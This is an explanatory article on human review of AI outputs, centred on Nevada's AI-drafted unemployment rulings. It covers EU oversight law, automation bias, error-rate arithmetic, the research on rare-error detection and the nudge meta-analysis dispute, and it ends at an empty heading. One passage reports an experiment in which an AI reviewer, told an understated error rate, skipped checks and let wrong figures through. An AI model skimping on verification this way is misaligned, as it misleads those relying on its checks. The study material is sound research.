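# Human Review and Sign-off of AI Outputs: How Well It Works and How to Design It

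## What a review step is, and where the law requires one

In human review of AI outputs, a person reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it before it affects other people. Public agencies and hospitals use human review to guard against mistakes, and European Union law requires some form of it for certain systems. A rule can require a reviewer, but the reviewer can correct a mistake only if they notice it and have the time and authority to act on it.

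### A benefits appeal in Nevada

In Nevada, a person can appeal a decision on unemployment benefits to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Limited staff and strict legal standards delayed these rulings, according to the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025). The state began working with Google on a remedy in September 2023. In the new process, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an AI system compares the transcript of a Zoom hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law. It then produces a recommended decision, and the referee must verify the findings and legal references. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that officials expected the time needed to write a ruling to fall from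 several hours to five minutes in some cases. Disappointing accuracy held up the rollout, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

A *review step* is the point at which the referee must accept, change or reject the draft before it takes effect. If the referee agrees with the draft, they sign it. This *sign-off* is a recorded act by which a named person approves the output and takes responsibility for it. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* explains that if the referee disagrees, the agency revises the document and investigates what went wrong.

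An invented example shows how to measure such a step. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 100 of them wrong. The referees detect and correct 60, so their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that they detect, is 60 per cent. They also change 18 of the 900 correct drafts for the worse, so their *false override rate* is 2 per cent. After review, 58 rulings are wrong, made up of the 40 that the referees missed and the 18 that they spoiled. The *residual error rate* is 5.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without review.

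Accepting the 40 wrong drafts is *over-reliance*, and rejecting the 18 good ones is *under-reliance*. A common cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. In remarks printed by Carson Now, a Nevada lawmaker, Daly, described how it might set in: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that aviation researchers documented the bias long ago and that psychologists treat it mainly as a matter of missing or misplaced attention.

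Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice or to miss problems the system did not flag. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for closer review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that staff will decide every selected case. Staff can clear a claimant whom the model picked wrongly, but this process does not send them incorrect payments that the model missed.

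If Nevada wanted its referees to catch more errors, it could make the button for changing a draft as prominent as the button for approving it. That would be a *nudge*, or choice-architecture intervention, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives. An *accountability prompt* would tell referees that they are responsible for the ruling or must justify it. *Cognitive forcing* would make referees think before accepting a draft, for example by keeping it hidden until they have recorded their own ruling. To test whether any of this helped, the agency could place a draft containing a *seeded error*, or known mistake, among the real ones, count how many referees detect it, and withdraw the draft before it reaches a claimant. Even a clear gain in Nevada would not establish *transfer*, which means that the same effect appears with different people, tasks or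 systems, such as radiologists reading scans.

### Four arrangements

Nevada chose to have a person approve each ruling before it goes out. This can stop a wrong ruling, even one of a rare type, before someone loses their benefits. But a referee who reads only the draft cannot tell when it leaves out testimony. Approving every ruling also takes a lot of staff time, because the work grows with the number of rulings, and an agency that bought the tool to save referees' time has a constant reason to keep the check short.

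In an independent second reading, a second person reaches a conclusion from the transcript and the documents without seeing the system's draft, so the draft cannot influence them. The agency then compares the two conclusions. But if the transcription software dropped a "not" from a witness's answer, the system and the reader may well make the same mistake. The agency also pays for nearly the whole job twice and needs a rule for settling disagreements.

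In monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. This suits outputs that come too fast for anyone to approve one by one. A watchful operator can stop a run of failures but cannot undo the earlier ones. A plausible but wrong decision in one person's file does not look unusual, so the operator will probably never notice it.

A later audit re-examines a sample of finished cases. It comes too late to prevent the original harm, although the organisation can reopen cases that were wrongly decided. Its strength is that an auditor can estimate the residual error rate and see patterns across files, such as more refusals for one group of claimants, that a referee handling one file at a time would miss. Small samples are likely to miss rare errors. If a fault affects one ruling in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an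 affected ruling.

Strictly speaking, monitoring and auditing are not review steps, because with both, outputs take effect without anyone's approval. An organisation can add either to a review step, and an audit is one way to learn whether the review step works.

### What the review is for

People ask for human review for different reasons, which do not always coincide. They may want fewer errors. They may want to protect the person affected by the decision by having a reviewer who considers the circumstances and can explain and change the result. Or they may want to know who is accountable for the decision.

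A referee who signs every draft unread satisfies the wish for a responsible name and catches nothing. An anonymous panel that corrects half the errors does useful work, yet gives the claimant nobody to argue with. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital tool, "DocBot", to make a related point: patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate and the doctor had no power to alter it. (Some critics go further and argue that laws requiring review give false assurance in general.)

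Some human assessors have no power to change a tool's output. In Australia, assessors collect the data that the government's Integrated Assessment Tool uses to work out how much support an older person may receive. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors could not override the tool, and that many people whose health had worsened received a lower level of support after asking for a reassessment. An assessor who noticed an error could therefore not correct it for the claimant. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025. When the article was published, the upper house had passed a bill to allow overrides, but the lower house had not.

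### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components and products covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it in its own work. In Nevada, Google would be the provider and the state agency would be the deployer.

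Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseers must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

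- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article creates no general duty to approve every output and sets no minimum catch rate. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not require either person to work without seeing the match. EU or national lawmakers may lift the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider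 it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in operation. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. A later audit would have little evidence to examine without these logs.

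What counts as "effective" remains unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards as an open challenge and says that tests of compliance are likely to be complex. Some official guidance exists, including the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AESIA.

These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that Annex III covers access to essential services,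 so a European counterpart of the Nevada tool would most likely fall under the 2027 date.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

### Who has to counter automation bias

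To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They find little explanation for the choice in the legislative history. Their main objection is that the Act, following the model of product safety law, requires the provider to make overseers aware of the bias, even though the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not how many cases a reviewer gets in a day, how tired or well trained that reviewer is, or what happens to someone who approves a bad output.

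Providers may therefore treat the duty as met once they add a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and an untested warning may change nothing. They also find it plausible that deployers share the duty for the causes of bias they control, though the text does not say so. They argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 only make sense together with Article 14.

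A provider anxious to comply could also create the opposite problem by designing its system to encourage doubt. Reviewers would then reject more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases they got wrong, even though the provider had met its obligation. The Act makes this easier because it doesn't address under-reliance.

Enforcement looks difficult. One bad approval rarely proves automation bias, because showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-running an office's review process as an experiment would be slow and costly. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for signs of inattention. The correct answer is also often in dispute. In an example they take from other researchers, a hiring system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview.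 The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below a provider's 80 per cent fairness threshold, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not treat that threshold as decisive.

Some systems are exempt from these duties. A provider may assess for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 would then not apply, even though automation bias can give such a supporting tool a great deal of influence in practice. To address the wider problem, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now in preparation refer to current research on how people work with AI, for deployers as well as providers.

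### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with adequate safeguards, or where the person consents. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR alongside the Omnibus, and these were still being negotiated when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

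Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated assessments lenders use when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier summarise the court's test as whether the automated result decisively determined the final decision, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The court considered the whole process of granting a loan, not only who was formally in charge.

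Regulators have been more hopeful about oversight. In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities said that "qualified" human oversight could secure the right under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that it is still unclear how much human involvement is required, and that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. If European referees signed nearly every AI draft without returning to the evidence, their authority to refuse would probably not settle whether the decisions were automated. A claimant would still struggle to bring the case, because an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person actually made the decision.

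## Theory: when a reviewer lowers the error rate

In the invented Nevada example, the referees' review cut the share of wrong rulings from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. If the system were more accurate, or the referees slightly more likely to change correct drafts, the same review could leave claimants with no fewer wrong rulings than they would get without it.

### The residual error rate

Let p be the AI's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. The errors that the reviewer misses make up a share p(1 − h) of all outputs, and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils make up a share (1 − p)f. The residual error rate e is the sum:

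e = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The referees catch 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 3 per cent of the correct drafts. Of the 50 wrong drafts, 20 get through. Of the 950 correct ones, the referees wrongly change 28.5 on average. That makes 48.5 wrong rulings, compared with 50 without review.

Review lowers the error rate only if e is smaller than p, which requires

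f < ph / (1 − p)

In this example f must stay below about 3.2 per cent. If Google improved the system until only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, and the referees still caught 60 per cent of errors, the limit would drop to about 0.6 per cent, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil. If the referees still changed 3 per cent of correct drafts, review would raise the number of wrong rulings per 1,000 from 10 to about 34.

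The formula assumes that the reviewer properly corrects every error they catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case reviews in the main US food-assistance programme, instead assumes that 80 per cent of corrections succeed. At that rate, the Nevada referees would correct only 48 per cent of the wrong drafts, and 54.5 rulings would be wrong after review, more than without it. The formula also counts every false override as a wrong ruling. If a rejected draft goes to someone else for a fresh decision, the false override may only cause a delay.

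Even a review that removes errors may cost more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition under which review is worth having, which in the notation used here is p − e > c/L, where c is the cost of reviewing one output and L is the loss from one error. In the first Nevada calculation, p − e is 0.0015. If a wrong ruling did $1,000 of harm, the agency should pay no more than $1.50 to have a draft reviewed, which would buy very little of a referee's time.

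### Suspicion and skill

If an agency is unhappy with a 60 per cent catch rate, telling its referees to be more suspicious will probably help little. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe judgments from imperfect evidence, separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how cautiously they choose between answers (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

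A referee who reads a draft has some degree of doubt about it. Wrong drafts raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong rulings read well and some correct ones look odd. The referee rejects a draft when the doubt passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference in average doubt between wrong and correct drafts, measured in standard deviations. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a referee with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 3 per cent has a d′ of about 2.1.

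A referee who becomes more suspicious, and changes nothing else, lowers the threshold. More wrong drafts then pass it, and so do more correct ones. Clearer evidence, such as the relevant passage of the transcript beside each finding, or a better knowledge of the law, can raise d′ instead. The referee can then catch more errors without spoiling more good drafts. This table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts of which 50 are wrong:

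| Referee | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Original referee | 60% | 3% | 48.5 |
| More suspicious, same d′ | 72% | 6% | 71 |
| Better evidence, d′ of 2.7 | 80% | 3% | 38.5 |
| Less suspicious, same d′ | 38% | 0.7% | 38 |

In the bottom row, with the original evidence and skill, the referee makes the fewest wrong rulings by letting most of the AI's errors through. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small fall in the false override rate outweighs a large fall in the catch rate.

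This holds only if both mistakes do equal harm. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out that the best criterion depends on how common the signals are, on sensitivity, and on how much good or harm each outcome does. If missing a wrong draft did ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct one, the referee should aim for a catch rate of about 78 per cent and accept a false override rate of nearly 9 per cent. An agency therefore has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false override before it asks reviewers to be more suspicious.

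The last two rows also show why accuracy is a poor way to compare review screens. The two referees make almost the same number of wrong rulings, yet one catches twice as many errors as the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, cannot show whether a design has moved the reviewer's threshold.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, fitted a signal detection model to ten datasets in which people judged cases such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. The data contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants could not tell correct from incorrect AI advice well enough, and they kept their first judgment too often. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they took its advice in only 34 per cent of cases.

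In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, but this did not clearly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. Showing reviewers more material does not necessarily give them better evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring. A referee who reads only a draft has no such cue that testimony is missing from it.

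### Rare errors

The break-even calculation held the catch rate at 60 per cent while the AI improved, but research on visual search suggests that it might fall as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. Researchers call the increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

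Trained professionals seem to be prone to it too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. False alarms rose from 20 per cent in the clinic to 27 per cent in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they believed the patients were real.

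Most of the effect appears to come from a change in the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were not published.

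If the same happens in AI review, a more accurate system would lower both the catch rate and the false override rate. Evans and colleagues point out that caution about reporting rare events is usually wise, and the bottom row of the table shows the arithmetic behind this. That caution becomes harmful where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

An AI with a moderate error rate can still make some kinds of error very rarely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. A reviewer might similarly learn to catch wrong dates, which the AI often produces, but overlook the one draft in a thousand that cites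 a repealed law.

These results may not carry over to drafts. Nearly all of them come from searching images, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a medical task, perhaps because the task was easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reported that many misses disappeared once people could correct their last response, but not in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn this immediately. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people respond to rarity in the opposite way and start to count more things as targets.

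The effect has been hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a later study by Wolfe and others tested seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

### Long shifts and lost practice

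People who watch for rare events also tend to detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

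Vigilance experiments are an imperfect comparison for a review step. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that participants in these experiments look for signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft ruling also stays in view. The vigilance decrement therefore applies better to an operator who monitors a running system than to a referee, though a referee may still read less carefully after many drafts in one day.

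Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch over the machine. The operator practises the task less and loses the skill needed to notice a fault and take over, although the cases left for people are often the hardest. If the designers chose the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator may also have no sound basis for judging its decisions. In Nevada, referees who once wrote every ruling could check a draft against their own experience. Those hired after the change might never have written a ruling, so their d′ could be lower from the start.

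In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency and bias mainly in terms of attention. People with several tasks give less attention to a system they consider reliable. If nothing goes wrong, they take this as confirmation and attend even less, while an obvious failure can restore their attention for a time. Even when they look at information that contradicts the system, they can fail to take it in. On this account, a log showing that a referee opened the transcript would not prove that they had checked the draft against it.

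### When checking does not seem worth the time

A reviewer with full attention and good evidence may still decide to check very little. Lijo (2026) models this decision with search theory in *Counting the Bandages*. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), so each further minute adds less than the one before. An error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that gets through takes c minutes to deal with later. To minimize the expected total time, the reviewer should not check at all if the AI's error rate is below κ/(c − R).

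In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, which puts the limit at about 0.85 per cent. If the AI's error rate is above that limit, the worker checks just long enough to bring the share of outputs that go out wrong down to 0.85 per cent. When the AI gets 5 per cent of its drafts wrong, the worker spends nearly nine minutes on each draft and catches 83 per cent of the errors. At 1 per cent, the worker spends less than a minute and catches 15 per cent. The better AI therefore saves time but leaves just as many errors. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and the model leaves out false overrides.

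The 600 minutes of trouble from a missed error often fall on someone other than the referee. Suppose they fall on the claimant and the agency, and the referee expects only 60 minutes of trouble. The error rate above which checking is worth the referee's time then rises to 10 per cent, so if the AI gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong, it makes sense for the referee to sign every draft unread. Accountability prompts are meant to narrow the gap between the trouble the referee expects and the trouble others face. Making errors quicker to find also makes checking more worthwhile, and it does not depend on the reviewer's sense of duty.

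A wrong belief about the AI has a similar effect. A referee who thinks the system errs in 0.5 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 5 per cent, will not check at all. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated it tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Lijo states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

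### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

An agency could respond to a low catch rate by adding a second referee, as hospitals do with two-person checks. If each referee misses 40 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of errors. Of 50 wrong drafts, eight would get past both referees, compared with 20 for one.

Two referees' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone and the referees may have had the same training. If m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, both referees miss a share m² + rm(1 − m) of the wrong drafts. With m at 40 per cent and r at 0.5, that share is 28 per cent, or 14 of 50 wrong drafts. The second referee therefore catches half as many additional errors as if the misses were independent.

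*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* provides direct evidence that some misses are due to the item and not to chance. In its experiment, people searched the same displays twice. With some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent expected by chance. With others, double misses were no more common than chance would predict.

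People and AI systems can also share blind spots. Berger and colleagues used their datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement, with neither person seeing the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. The AI could not have influenced them, so the most likely explanation is that the cases that mislead the AI also mislead people.

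Overall, this procedure was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. It was about 12 points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong. It might therefore suit an organisation that wants the most correct decisions, but not one that wants a safeguard against the AI's errors. It also needs the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

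A second reviewer can add errors too. Suppose either referee alone may change a draft, each wrongly changes 3 per cent of correct drafts, and all their mistakes are independent. Together they wrongly change about 56 of the 950 correct drafts. They also both miss eight errors, so 64 rulings are wrong, more than with one referee or none. Requiring both to agree before changing a draft would protect the correct ones, but an error would then survive whenever either referee missed it.

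### What an experiment could refute

The formula for the residual error rate only adds up the two kinds of wrong output, so no experiment can refute it. But an experiment could refute the assumption that h and f stay the same when p changes. An experimenter could give two groups of reviewers the same known errors, with errors in 20 per cent of one group's drafts and 1 per cent of the other's. Equal catch rates would count against a low-prevalence effect in that task.

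False override rates would help identify the cause. If the rarity of errors makes reviewers demand more evidence before rejecting a draft, the group with few errors should also reject fewer correct drafts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, offers a rival explanation. If reviewers' attention drifts, catch rates could fall even if they demand no more evidence while paying attention, and misses should cluster in periods when their minds wander.

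The prediction about urging suspicion is just as easy to test if the experimenter measures both h and f. A warning that raised h and left f unchanged would refute the claim that warnings only move the threshold. It would not refute signal detection theory, because the warning might have raised d′ by making people read more carefully. Measuring the time spent on each draft would help show whether they did. The study also needs to include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score if all the outputs were wrong.

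To test for a vigilance decrement, the experimenter can put the drafts in random order and check whether reviewers miss more errors late in the session. To test for correlated misses, the experimenter can have two people review the same drafts separately. If each misses 40 per cent of the errors and both miss the same 16 per cent or so, their misses are close to independent.

Lijo's model leads to a riskier prediction that reviewers with an accurate view of the AI will let through the same share of errors after the AI improves, as long as checking is still worthwhile. A clear fall in that share would count against the model. So would a group that trusted the AI too much but worked faster and more accurately than a group that knew the AI's true error rate.

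Testing Bainbridge's claim about lost skill requires much longer studies, in which some staff keep deciding cases themselves while others only review. Parasuraman and Manzey's account is harder to refute as a whole. It combines the person, the system and the workload, so a defender can blame a failed prediction on whichever factor the experimenter did not control. But its parts can be tested separately. If reviewers with a second task caught as many errors as those without one, the claim about competing demands would be wrong for that setting.

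## Meta-analyses and field trials of nudges

A reminder on the review screen costs an agency much less than a second referee. Researchers have tested hundreds of nudges outside AI, on choices such as what to eat or whether to save for retirement. Their trials give some idea of how large an effect to expect and how well it carries over between settings, though most of the tasks are simpler than checking a draft.

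### How a nudge meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The researchers search for studies that meet fixed criteria, convert each result to a common scale and take an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. Because the studies measure different things, such as calories eaten or forms returned, the common scale is often *Cohen's d*. This is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and the control group, divided by the standard deviation. (It is not the d′ of signal detection theory.)

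Suppose referees catch 60 of 100 seeded errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15. A nudge with a d of 0.43 would raise the average to about 66, while one with a d of 0.04 would raise it to less than 61.

Publication bias can make a small effect look like a large one. Suppose a nudge raises enrolment in a savings plan by 1 percentage point, and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 2.25 points. Their estimates will vary widely by chance, and only those above about 4.4 points will count as statistically significant benefits. If journals publish only these, every published estimate will be more than four times the true effect. Averaging the published estimates will not correct this, because the lower estimates that would have balanced them are missing.

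Small trials have larger standard errors, so an estimate must be larger to reach significance. Analysts therefore suspect publication bias when small trials report bigger effects than large ones. The pattern may also arise because researchers use small trials for stronger nudges, such as an in-person conversation.

### The 2022 dispute

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They reported an average effect size of d = 0.45, which became 0.43 after they corrected their data. They expected about 15 per cent of nudges to backfire because the effects varied so much. They also found signs of publication bias and estimated the average under moderate and severe bias. They considered severe bias only partly supported by the evidence, and kept the unadjusted average as their main result.

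Three groups of researchers objected in July 2022 in PNAS, the journal that had published the study. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) fitted several models of how publication bias might work and gave most weight to those that best predicted the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0 to 0.14. In their analysis, the data supported a zero average and a non-zero average about equally well, so the result does not show that the true average is zero.

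Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were more concerned about the variation. Even if the average were 0.08, 95 per cent of the effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08, although publication bias might cause much of that spread. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, noted that 63 per cent of the effects were below the overall average, which a few very large effects had pulled up. In four of the six areas of behaviour, the results stopped abruptly near zero, probably because researchers or journals had held back unfavourable ones.

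All the estimates in this table come from the same collection of studies:

| Analysis | Average d |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three corrections | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |

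Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) described 0.43 as an estimate uncorrected for publication bias and in line with other recent analyses (*Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*). According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, a summary of the exchange, they accepted that publication bias was a problem. Agreement with other uncorrected averages only weakly supports the estimate, because the same bias could have inflated them too.

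Broader syntheses have since shown a similar drop. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, a working paper on nudges and other methods of changing behaviour, reports an average effect of 0.063 after correction, with a lot of unexplained variation (abstract in RePEc's *nep-nud New Economics Papers*, 2025). *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that together cover 1,638 studies. The synthesis found an average d of 0.27 before correcting for small-study effects and 0.004 after, though its authors warn that such corrections can go too far.

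### Whether the average means anything

On their blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected to the averages on both sides of the dispute. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects among reminders and food nudges. The largest reminder effect, a d of 1.18, came from a trial that sent bedtime text messages to adolescents. The messages had no significant effect across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis included only the result for 20 white participants. The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served larger portions. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers on the cafeteria study, told the bloggers that it had not involved a nudge.

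The smallest food effect was −0.24, from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Averaging it with the pasta result gives 1.42, which is useless for predicting what either change would do. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn also reject the bias-corrected averages for this reason. They would ask exactly what a planned nudge changes and for whom, then read the best studies of similar nudges.

Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that good practice would not pool such different nudges, and said that in hindsight they would have titled their article "No Overall Evidence". But they defended the average as a protection against surprising results from tiny samples. Their method reduces the estimate for the bedtime messages from 1.18 to 0.07, which is more plausible for a sample of 20 people. They also estimated that only 21.5 per cent of the nudge effects are larger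 than 0.3. An average can thus give an agency a first guess about an untested nudge, but a large trial of a similar nudge in a similar task would be more informative.

In September 2026, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a post on the blog Replication Index, challenged the corrections on different grounds. It points out that 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With a centre near zero, such a curve includes many negative effects, so the models imply that these exist but remain unpublished. The data would look the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, and the models cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

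Replication Index therefore analysed the positive results alone. After correction for selection, their average d was 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). Replication Index also predicted that 72 per cent of the significant positive results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

This is good evidence that nudges sometimes work. It is less useful to an agency choosing an untried nudge, because the agency cannot know in advance that the effect will be positive and so needs an average that includes the failures. Using a nudge with a new group of people or on a new task also does not exactly repeat what was tested.

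### Trials by government nudge units

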